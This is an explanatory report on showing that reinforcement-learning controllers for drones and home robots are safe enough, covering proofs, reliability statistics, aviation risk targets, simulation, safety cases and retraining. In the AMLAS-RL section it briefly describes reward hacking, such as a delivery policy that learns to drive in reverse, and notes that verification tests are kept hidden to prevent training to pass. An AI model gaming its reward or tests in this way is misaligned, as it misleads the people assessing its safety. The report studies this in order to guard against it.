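Another approach is to train a second network to generate the camera images. In a benchmark based on an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, the generator takes the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 checks. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces one with a person on the taxiway, the proof doesn't apply when a person is there.

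Developers can avoid part of this problem by separating perception from control, as Swift's designers did. Developers can then prove properties of the control network for a stated range of estimation errors and test separately whether the vision system stays within that range. An end-to-end policy turns images directly into commands, so it has no separate control network to verify in this way.

### Commands that arrive on time

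Proving that a controller gives the right command isn't enough if the command arrives late, so engineers also need the *worst-case execution time*, the longest the program could take on the machine's processor. Ordinary timing tests find only the longest run that occurred during testing. The worst case can be longer if other programs interrupt the controller or if data has to come from slower memory.

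In *Development and validation of a safe reinforcement learning drone controller* (2025), Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues at the Technical University of Madrid trained a simulated drone to hold its position while avoiding a second drone that chases it at 6.5 metres per second. The network issues a command every 200 milliseconds, during which the pursuer covers 1.3 metres. The controller succeeded in 91 of 100 simulated episodes.

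The researchers then converted the network into C code and ran it on an embedded processor board while a separate computer simulated the flight. The board's software gives each program its own time slots and memory, which stops other tasks from delaying the controller. This setup is much closer to a real drone than a workstation is, but the researchers did not fly a drone in this test.

IPTC's *Flying Smarter and Safer* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own institute, reports that the controller met its 200-millisecond deadlines. But the paper gives no timing figures and leaves to future work the analysis of whether execution always finishes in that time. Meeting the deadline in every observed run would not establish the worst-case execution time.

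Small feedforward networks, which pass data from input to output without loops, should be among the easier programs to analyse for timing because they perform nearly the same calculations for every input. A model predictive controller, by contrast, may need more rounds of optimisation in a difficult situation.

### What a proof is worth when the model is wrong

The obvious objection to all these proofs is that real machines don't obey the equations exactly, as the Delft drone's flights showed.

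Engineers can allow for model error by including it in the proof as a disturbance. If the drone's distance from its path halves at each step, they can still prove that it stays within 0.5 metres of the path with a disturbance of up to 0.25 metres per step, provided it starts within that range. With a disturbance of 0.3 metres, the drone can drift up to 0.6 metres away, and the proof fails. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work that takes a similar approach to learned models, using a limit on how fast the functions can change to extend a guarantee from the model to the true system. In either case, someone has to measure the size of the error on the real machine, and a loose propeller or an unusual gust can cause a larger error than the one measured.

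Supporters of these proofs accept this objection but reply that proofs still remove a class of faults. If a verifier shows that a network never commands full thrust while the drone is above its target height, testers no longer need to search for a rare combination of inputs that makes it do so. When the property is false, the verifier often returns a specific input that violates it, which crash simulations may never find, and developers can use that input to reproduce and fix the fault.

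They also argue that a proof's starting states, equations and disturbance limits are all written down, so an assessor can challenge each of these assumptions. Testing also depends on assumptions, such as how closely the test room resembles a customer's home, but the results may not include them.

This argument has support in aviation. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark to the competition because it considers checking correctness and robustness crucial to showing that a network has no unintended functions. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, managed a two-year research project that studied guarantees of robustness and generalisation as possible evidence for approving machine learning in aircraft.

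The reply is persuasive for small motor-control networks, where checking the network alone may take seconds and can expose a real fault. It is much weaker for a closed-loop proof whose equations leave out wind, delay and sensor error. Developers can make such a proof more useful by monitoring its assumptions in flight. If the drone's measured acceleration differs from the model's prediction by more than the proof allows, the guarantee no longer applies, and the monitor can hand control to the fallback.

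## How much testing would show that a controller is safe enough

A proof covers only a model of the machine, so evidence about the machine itself has to come from running it and counting failures. Showing that failures almost never happen takes a very long time.

### The rule of three

Take a machine that fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, with each hour independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Testers find the highest plausible rate by setting this probability to 5%:

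e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If a machine runs for T hours without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/T per hour, because a machine with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) applies it to drones.

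Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years. A thousand home robots working eight hours a day would need 375 days. If one robot failed once during the trial, the same claim would take about 4.74 million hours, or 593 days for the thousand robots.

The robot would also have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once per million hours on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail about once per 28 million hours.

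Few robot makers have close to this much experience. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if they had worked among people the whole time and injured nobody, that record would show only that injuries occur less than about once every 22,000 hours.

### What 43 flights can show

M23, the most reliable of the Delft racing networks, completed 38 of its 43 flights, or 88.4%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75% to 96%. A drone with a true rate of 75% would do this well or better in only about 2.5% of 43-flight series, and one with a true rate of 96% would do this badly or worse about as rarely. The record is therefore consistent with a failure rate anywhere from one flight in four to one in 26.

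Even if all 43 flights had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as 7% per flight. The flights lasted about 17 minutes in total, so by the rule of three, a perfect record would have shown only that the drone fails fewer than about 11 times an hour.

Short tests are much better at exposing a bad controller than at showing that a controller is safe. A drone with a 99% success rate would fail five or more times in fewer than one in 10,000 such series, so M23's record is strong evidence that its success rate is below 99%.

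### When the arithmetic misleads

The rule of three assumes that the hours are independent, but a robot that repeats the same chores in the same room meets few new situations. A thousand hours in one flat are a weaker test than one hour in each of a thousand flats. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when independence is in doubt, further successes beyond some point can lower the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify. This is probably because closely linked tests would produce a long run of successes even from an unreliable system. The problem disappears if the system may be simple enough to contain no faults, as a nuclear reactor's protection system might be, but that would be hard to argue for a neural network.

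A network with frozen weights can have a failure rate even though it always gives the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that inputs arrive unpredictably from the surroundings, so failures occur at random times even though the faults were there from the start.

A controller's failure rate depends on where the machine works. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no method for converting a test result from one environment to another. The software also has to stay the same, so EASA requires developers to freeze the drone's configuration before test flights begin, and later changes can void the hours already flown.

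Failure counts also have to separate the types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. A home robot's log should therefore distinguish a needless stop from a failure to stop for a child.

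Interventions make failures harder to count. If a monitor stops a robot's arm, nobody finds out what the arm would have done. The assessor has to estimate it from the log, often with a simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulator.

### The failure rates that regulators ask for

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deciding what evidence a drone operation needs. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets its target at fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. This target is meant to make drones no more dangerous to these people than crewed aircraft are. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace and fewer than one per billion in mainly controlled airspace.

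SORA gives each operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI, and each level allows a tenth as many losses of control as the one below it. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each level's rate, though operators don't have to prove these rates by flying.

| SAIL | Loss of control allowed | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Once in 10 hours | 30 |
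| II | Once in 100 hours | 300 |
| III | Once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| IV | Once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| V | Once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| VI | Once in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 |

EASA accepts test hours as evidence up to SAIL III but considers the method infeasible from SAIL IV upward. The UK Civil Aviation Authority is more permissive, and its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* also lists 30,000 hours for SAIL IV.

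A SAIL III drone that loses control once in 1,000 hours can meet the target of one death per million flight hours only if no more than one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone. That fraction depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below, which a count of flight hours doesn't measure. A target per flight hour also doesn't limit total deaths. If 10,000 drones each flew two hours a day, they could kill seven people a year and still meet the target.

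The CAA also warns that counting operating hours does not allow accurate analysis of software, and asks for other methods suited to the level of risk, such as model checking. Three thousand hours may be good evidence about motors and batteries, but a learned controller's worst fault may appear only under a combination of conditions that never arose in those hours.

Safety standards for machinery also rate protective functions, such as a robot's emergency stop, by how rarely they may fail. If the limit for a home robot's stop function were one dangerous failure per million hours, showing this by operation alone would again take a thousand robots 375 days. Engineers can often calculate the failure rate of hardware from the known rates of its components instead, but they have no equivalent calculation for software.

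IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard also prescribes stricter development practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, criticised the lack of any agreement on how reliable these practices make software.

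The problem is worst for the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability too slowly. Littlewood and Strigini found in one program's records that the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

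### Dividing the target between a policy and a safeguard

An independent safeguard makes a target of one accident per million hours much easier to test. With the rates used earlier, the system meets the target if the policy issues a dangerous command no more than once in 100 hours and the safeguard misses no more than one in 10,000 of those commands. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a dangerous command would give 95% confidence that the policy is within its limit, and 30,000 interventions without a miss would give the same confidence for the safeguard. A test rig that staged one intervention a minute would finish in three weeks. The developer would then have at least 90% confidence that both are within their limits.

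This calculation assumes that the controller and the monitor fail independently, which can be false if they share a sensor. If one dangerous command in 100 comes from a faulty position sensor that the monitor also relies on, accidents happen about once in 10,000 hours, 100 times the target rate. The 300-hour test would probably not reveal this, and the staged interventions would reveal it only if they included that sensor fault.

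Butler and Finelli give a similar example with three programs that vote on each command. Each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. In a home robot, low sun through a window could make two vision networks fail at once, even if different companies had trained them. A contact bumper would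 be a better safeguard than a second network using the same camera, though a power fault could still disable both the bumper and the policy if they shared a supply.

### What simulation can add

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides the search for simulated failures into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. In the first task, an algorithm varies conditions such as wind and sensor error to steer the machine towards a crash. Some of these algorithms use RL, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes. Developers can use each crash found to fix a problem, but a search that finds none doesn't establish a failure rate, because it doesn't sample conditions in proportion to how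 often they occur in use.

*Importance sampling* does give a rate. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, and the calculation then corrects for this by giving each crash a weight of

(how often the condition occurs in reality) / (how often it occurs in the simulation)

Suppose a violent gust occurs in one in 10,000 real flights, and the developers include it in half of 1,000 simulated flights. Each crash in a gust then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 200 flights crash, all in gusts, the estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 25,000 flights. Ordinary simulation would need an average of 25,000 flights to produce one such crash.

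The estimate depends on how often gusts really occur. If they occur in one flight in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The method can also miss a type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested a problem with three separate failure regions, and one common approach missed the third, which biased its estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples. Such guarantees cover sampling error, but not the error from a simulator that leaves out a cause of crashes.

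Developers can also list the situations a machine should handle and test each one. Ten factors with five settings each give nearly 10 million combinations, so testers have to choose among them. Checking which situations the tests cover can reveal a gap, such as having no test with a child on the stairs. The test results give an overall failure rate only if the testers know how often each situation arises. Passing a test in simulation means little if the simulator can't reproduce the ways the machine could fail in that situation.

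*ScenicProver* (2025) combines simulation results with written assumptions about each component to calculate a minimum probability that the whole system meets a requirement. Its drone case study sets a safe clearance of 1 metre from walls and the floor. It also sets a maximum satellite positioning error of 1.5 metres in poor reception, which developers would have to check on real drones.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the machine's real computer runs the controller while a second computer simulates everything else. The test includes the real processor's delays, but it usually runs no faster than a real flight. Its main advantages are that a crash does no damage and many test benches can run at once. EASA lets developers replace some flight hours with laboratory hours if they can show that the laboratory hours give at least as much confidence. Showing this would be difficult for a drone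 that relies on a camera, since Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator did not accurately reproduce the vision errors behind some real crashes.

Developers can use real trials to correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of tests both on a real robot arm and in a matching simulation, then run many more in simulation alone. One version of their estimate is

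average result of the extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose the extra simulations give a success rate of 90%, and in 50 paired trials the real arm succeeds 40 times and the simulated one 45 times. The simulator overstates success by 10 percentage points in those pairs, so the estimate is 80%. The method saved 20–25% of the real trials, but it gave no benefit when the simulation differed too much from reality. It is useful for measuring how often a robot completes a chore. If an accident happens once in a million hours, the real trials would almost certainly contain none, so they would reveal almost nothing about the simulator's error.

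Computing is now cheap enough for developers to simulate far more hours than they could ever run on hardware, which partly answers the objections of the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in 2011 but pointed out that confidence in the results then depends on the test software, including the program that decides whether each test has passed. They still considered their original message valid.

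### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show what an assessor with almost no prior belief can conclude. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a machine runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give it an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, we need either a million failure-free hours of testing or a strong belief before testing that the machine was already that good. If the test lasted only 1,000 hours, nearly all of our confidence would come from that prior belief.

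*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits how much an assessor has to assume. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the system meets its design target. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

This method can give some credit for experience in different conditions. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor's confidence rises from 80% to 84.4% after 200 failure-free scenarios in new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to 89.9%, and the benefit levels off. Adverse scenarios there were rarer in the new conditions (9%) than in the old ones (14%). A robot moving from a factory to a family home would probably face harder conditions, so its factory hours should count for less.

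*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends a separate safety system that uses no machine learning, because conventional verification can justify a stronger prior belief in that system than in the learned part. A prior belief based on simulation is only as good as the simulator's representation of failures.

### Releasing a machine in stages

Developers can also collect evidence in use, starting with few machines in low-risk places. In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II, flying over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, it could move to SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000, if the other operating conditions stay the same and any new hazards are under control. A drone that only just met the SAIL II limit would lose control about 30 times in those 3,000 hours, so it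 would have practically no chance of moving up.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more general method called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, the assessor calculates a cautious minimum for the probability of running without failure for a limited period ahead. The fleet's use can then expand as it accumulates hours without failure.

A fleet can grow slowly and still have a failure. If a fleet has run for 3,000 hours without a failure and adds 10% to its total hours at each stage, an assessor with almost no prior belief about the failure rate would put the chance of a failure at about 9% per stage. Reaching 3 million hours takes 73 stages, and the chance of getting there without a failure is only about one in 1,000. Staged release therefore can't replace strong evidence before the first stage. Its main benefit is that fewer machines are in use when the first failure occurs.

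Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that developers may have to release a self-driving car while its safety is still uncertain. They think this could be tolerable if the car is expected to be acceptably safe and feedback after release quickly reduces the uncertainty. Such feedback requires someone to report and investigate near misses, which is harder in private homes than in a commercial drone fleet.

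The ethical objection is that bystanders have not agreed to take part. EASA says that people involved in a drone operation should give informed consent, but someone walking below a delivery route has no chance to give or refuse it. A child visiting a home with a robot can't accept the risk either, even if the robot's buyer has accepted it personally.

The early stages of a release expose bystanders to risk without their permission, partly to find out how high the risk is. Airlines don't ask permission from everyone under a flight path either, but regulators approve an airliner only after extensive evidence that the risk is low. Supporters of self-driving cars can also argue that delay leads to more deaths, because human drivers kill people, but this argument is much weaker for a robot that folds towels.

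Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems could have looser safety targets early in their use. They argue that this should be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should justify it by claiming more than the technical evidence can prove. The objection about consent is weaker if the machine can do little harm even when its software fails completely, as with a light, slow robot or a drone over empty land.

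## Combining the evidence into a safety case

Simulations, proofs, flight hours and safeguards each address part of the risk, and someone has to judge whether together they are enough. A *safety case* puts that judgement in writing. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, follow the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The idea grew out of industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

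### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Supporting documents specify the pump and define "routine use" and "adequately safe". The top claim has one sub-claim for each hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The developer keeps dividing these claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly.

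At every level, the developer also writes down reasons the argument might be wrong. In the pump example, experience with other pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, a hazard missing from the list. The developer adds the hazard and a new claim to address it. Another doubt is whether patients will follow the user guide. The developer can check this with training records and audits, but only after the pump is in use.

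A doubt can be about a claim itself or about whether the evidence supports it. For example, Imrie and colleagues used an average as evidence that their simulated delivery vehicle met a limit on every trip, but an average can meet a limit even when some trips don't.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the term *defeaters* for recorded doubts. In its method, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim that depends on the doubted point unsupported, including the top claim. The developer has to refute the doubt, change the machine or the argument, or explicitly accept a small remaining risk. Refuted defeaters can stay on file so that a later assessor can check the reasoning.

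### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. The UK's Military Aviation Authority lists it as available guidance in a notice to industry (MAA, 2025). AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for reinforcement learning.

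| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the RL component | Safety requirements for the RL component | Limits on failed trips, collisions and time in unsafe zones |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements from stage 1 | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | Unchanged, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
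| 3. Data management | Requirements from stage 2 | Data requirements and their justification; plans for training, internal tests and verification | 500 training episodes and 1,000 internal trials |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements; training and internal test plans | Policy, development log and internal test results | Passed |
| 5. Verification | Requirements, verification plan and policy | Verification results and log | Failed near the obstacle |
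| 6. Deployment | Policy, system requirements and descriptions, realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Not reached |

Each stage also produces a section of the written argument. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

The main differences between AMLAS-RL and AMLAS come from how RL works. In supervised learning, a tester can often mark a single output right or wrong, such as a label saying that a photograph contains a pedestrian. But a single wheel command from an RL controller is rarely safe or unsafe in itself, because the harm depends on what happens next. AMLAS-RL therefore sets requirements for whole trajectories, and its log of erroneous behaviour has to record sequences of states.

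In RL, the simulator generates the training data as the policy learns, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. The four properties that AMLAS requires of data therefore apply to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated physics has to match reality (accuracy) and cover the operating domain (completeness). The simulated inputs have to resemble those of the deployed machine (relevance), and training has to revisit situations often enough (balance).

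A policy can earn a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking, so the reward can't serve as evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The verification team therefore uses measures separate from the reward, and keeps its plan from the developers so that they can't train the policy to pass.

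This separation worked in the vehicle example, where the verification team's trials near the obstacle exposed failures that the developers' tests had missed. The team also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and checked it with a formal tool. The model gave a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and an average of 17.5 steps in unsafe zones, but these figures did not reveal the weakness near the obstacle.

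The example is a much poorer test of simulator validity, because Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They used no physical vehicle, and their account of stage 6 is hypothetical. The requirements were also far too loose for use near people, because they allowed a collision on one trip in ten. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a real robot. They also describe a safety case for an RL component on a small physical car, but its developers applied only three AMLAS stages, and did so after finishing the component.

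### The same drone over a solar farm and a street

Suppose a company has a 2-kilogram inspection drone in which an RL policy controls the motors and conventional software plans the route. The company first wants to fly it 20 metres above a fenced solar farm. The top claim in the company's safety case might be that this version of the drone is acceptably safe for inspecting this farm by day, in light wind, while nobody is inside the fence.

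The safety case depends mainly on two sub-claims, that nobody is inside the fence during a flight and that the drone can't come down outside it. Locked gates and a search before take-off support the first. To support the second, the company could fit a separate device, with its own satellite receiver and battery, that cuts the motors if the drone crosses an inner boundary.

The company can calculate where that boundary should be. A drone in level flight takes about 2 seconds to fall 20 metres. If a fault could drive it at 20 metres per second, it would travel up to 40 metres while falling and another 10 during a half-second delay before the cut-off. The boundary must therefore be at least 50 metres inside the fence, plus a margin for wind and position error. The device also needs a height limit, because a drone falling from higher up would travel further.

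This argument hardly depends on how well the network flies, since a crash would damage only the drone and some panels. The safety case should still record that a damaged battery could set dry grass alight and that the fire could spread beyond the fence.

The company then wants to inspect buildings along a busy street with the same drone and the same weights.

| Claim | Evidence from the solar farm | Over the street |
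|---|---|---|
| The network's commands stay within set limits | Proof for a stated range of inputs | Carries over if the inputs stay in that range |
| The motors and battery are reliable | Bench tests and flight hours | Mostly carries over |
| The drone stays stable in wind | Flights over open ground | Needs flights in gusts around buildings |
| The position estimate is accurate | Flights under open sky | Needs new tests, since buildings block and reflect satellite signals |
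| Nobody is underneath | Fence and search | False |
| Cutting the motors is safe | Empty ground | False |

In the last row, the main safeguard, cutting the motors, becomes a hazard because it would drop the drone among pedestrians with about 390 joules of energy. The company therefore needs a fallback controller, a parachute or both.

The policy's failure rate also matters. Suppose there is one pedestrian for every 20 square metres, a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 1 square metre, and every hit is fatal. One loss of control in 20 then kills someone. To meet the target of one death per million flight hours, the drone could lose control only once in 50,000 hours. By the rule of three, the company would need 150,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate. If a parachute prevented 99% of these deaths, the drone could lose control once in 500 hours. To demonstrate both rates,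 the company would then need 1,500 failure-free hours and about 300 parachute tests without a failure.

The solar farm hours would contribute little to the claims about wind and positioning. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions replaced only about 120 in the new ones. Even that substitution assumed 90% confidence that the new conditions were no worse than the old, whereas a street is clearly worse than a solar farm.

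### A home robot near a toddler

A 30-kilogram humanoid robot whose balance depends on an RL policy might share a home with a toddler. No fence separates them, so the safety case has to show that the robot rarely falls on or strikes the child, or that it would do little harm if it did.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events involving humanoids and people into twelve accident modes. The most common was a fall onto a person (18 events), followed by a strike from an arm or the torso (15) and movement caused by a perception error (13). These counts help identify hazards, but they don't give a rate per hour of use.

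Several of the claims that the case needs have no accepted evidence, meaning no agreed test with an agreed pass mark:

- **The robot's touch won't seriously injure a toddler.** The best-known contact limits are in ISO/TS 15066, which ISO (2016) restricts to industrial robots. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, they began as requirements for workplaces. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new standard on injury thresholds as a project that started in June 2025.
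- **A toddler would survive the robot's fall without serious injury.** This depends on where the robot lands and whether the child is pinned against the floor.
- **The robot falls rarely enough in homes.** Makers don't publish fall rates from homes, and nobody has agreed what rate would be acceptable.
- **The robot detects a toddler in time.** A test would have to include a child crawling behind a sofa, lying under a blanket or holding the robot's leg.
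- **The robot's emergency response is safe.** A robot that sits down to avoid falling could sit on the child.

*Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes tests in which a 200-kilogram mobile robot hit a child dummy fixed to a wall at 2 and 6 kilometres per hour. The impact energies were about 31 and 278 joules, close to those of a 30-kilogram humanoid walking and toppling, respectively. But the injuries could be very different, because a heavy base pushing sideways loads the body differently from a robot landing on a child's head.

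A gentle push can also be dangerous if the person falls. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that dummy tests with service robots and similar machines predicted severe head injuries from hitting the ground after the first impact.

Padding may help, but the existing measurements mostly concern damage to the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests that made a humanoid fall by cutting its power, tripping it and making it slip. Padding reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. This is good evidence that the robot can survive hitting a floor, but a padded robot that falls on someone still lands with its full weight.

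Prather (2025) concludes more generally in *IEEE Humanoid Report of Future Standards Development* that the current standards framework is not designed for humanoids. For now, a developer could make a stronger case by narrowing the top claim to a closed room with no child in it. The door would then serve the same purpose as the solar farm's fence, and the case would need evidence that the robot stops safely when someone leaves the door open.

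### Watching the machine after release

A safety case depends on predictions about use, and some of them will be wrong. UL 4600, a safety case standard for autonomous products, requires *safety performance indicators*. The standard covers light drones, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes each indicator as linking a claim to a measurement and a threshold. For the street drone, an indicator could be how often its camera and satellite receiver disagree about its position by more than 2 metres. If that happens too often, the claim about positioning is no longer supported.

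*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) proposes raising confidence in a claim while its indicators stay within limits and cutting it immediately after a violation. This asymmetry is sensible because a long period without violations may only mean that the system has faced nothing difficult.

Operators also need to detect *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in use and those in training. A monitor can compare each observation with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Developers often set the alarm threshold to limit false alarms, for example to 5% of successful runs. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the 5% limit. Companies whose customers complain about needless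 stops will be tempted to raise the threshold, but the same paper warns that raising it just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

Incident logs need to cover both the failure and the seconds before it. Hawkins recommends also collecting reports about similar systems and, if necessary, restricting or stopping operation while engineers assess a new problem.

Robots running the same network weights share the same faults, so one serious incident may justify stopping a whole fleet. A remote stop can reach every connected machine quickly, but each one still has to land or sit down safely. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a hardware change, such as a new gripper, can invalidate behaviour in a way that returning to the previous software does not fix.

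The safety case needs a separate argument about hacking, because failure rates from ordinary use don't apply to an attacker who looks for the worst command. PX4's RAPTOR lets operators replace a drone's weights by uploading a file, so a developer using such a system should make the drone reject any file without a valid digital signature. The monitor and fallback should run where a remote attacker can't change them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists cybersecurity changes among those that can undermine a deployment claim. Even a security patch may therefore need new safety tests, during which the weakness remains unpatched.

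### What survives when the network changes

Retraining changes the network, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. For a small motor-control network, the simplest solution is to rerun the proof, which took 33 seconds for the simulated quadrotor described earlier. Some tools use the old proof to guide the verification of a related network, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). But even when the network stays the same, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that reusing parts of one proof in another was sometimes very unlikely to save any time.

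Test hours are much harder to replace. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they count only for the software version tested. A drone with 3,000 failure-free hours therefore starts again from zero after retraining, unless its developer can justify some credit for the old hours. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that give such credit when an assessor has reason to believe the new version is an improvement. A higher average score only weakly supports that belief.

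*Regression tests* repeat old tests on a new version of a policy to find anything it does worse than the old one. If the old policy passed 950 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 970, the new one could still fail 10 that the old one passed, and those 10 might all involve a child on the stairs. Developers should compare the versions scenario by scenario and keep some tests hidden so that nobody trains the policy to pass them.

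A safety filter that works for any command keeps its guarantee after the policy changes, as long as the machine and the filter's assumptions stay the same. Even so, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing the new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because an update can affect how they work together.

Developers can also restrict how far the weights may move. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do this in three steps:

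1. They list every state in which at least one action is dangerous, along with the safe actions in that state.
2. They calculate a range around each weight and prove that any network within those ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state.
3. They retrain the policy on a new task and, after each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

The researchers tested this on a small grid world called Frozen Lake, where the policy has to avoid holes in the ice. All three methods in the table learned the new task perfectly. The scores are for the original task after retraining.

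| Retraining method | Dangerous states handled safely | Runs with no unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO with a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

Forgetting the safe action in 12% of the dangerous states made 90% of the runs unsafe. SafeAdapt prevented this, but its guarantee covers only the original task, and it needs a complete list of states and a limited set of actions. A drone's speed and tilt vary continuously, so nobody could list all its states.

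A policy that keeps learning in use is the hardest to assure, because no fixed version exists to test. If 10,000 home robots each learned from their own household, their networks would soon all differ. The developer could no longer pool their operating hours as evidence about one controller, and a fault might exist in only one robot.

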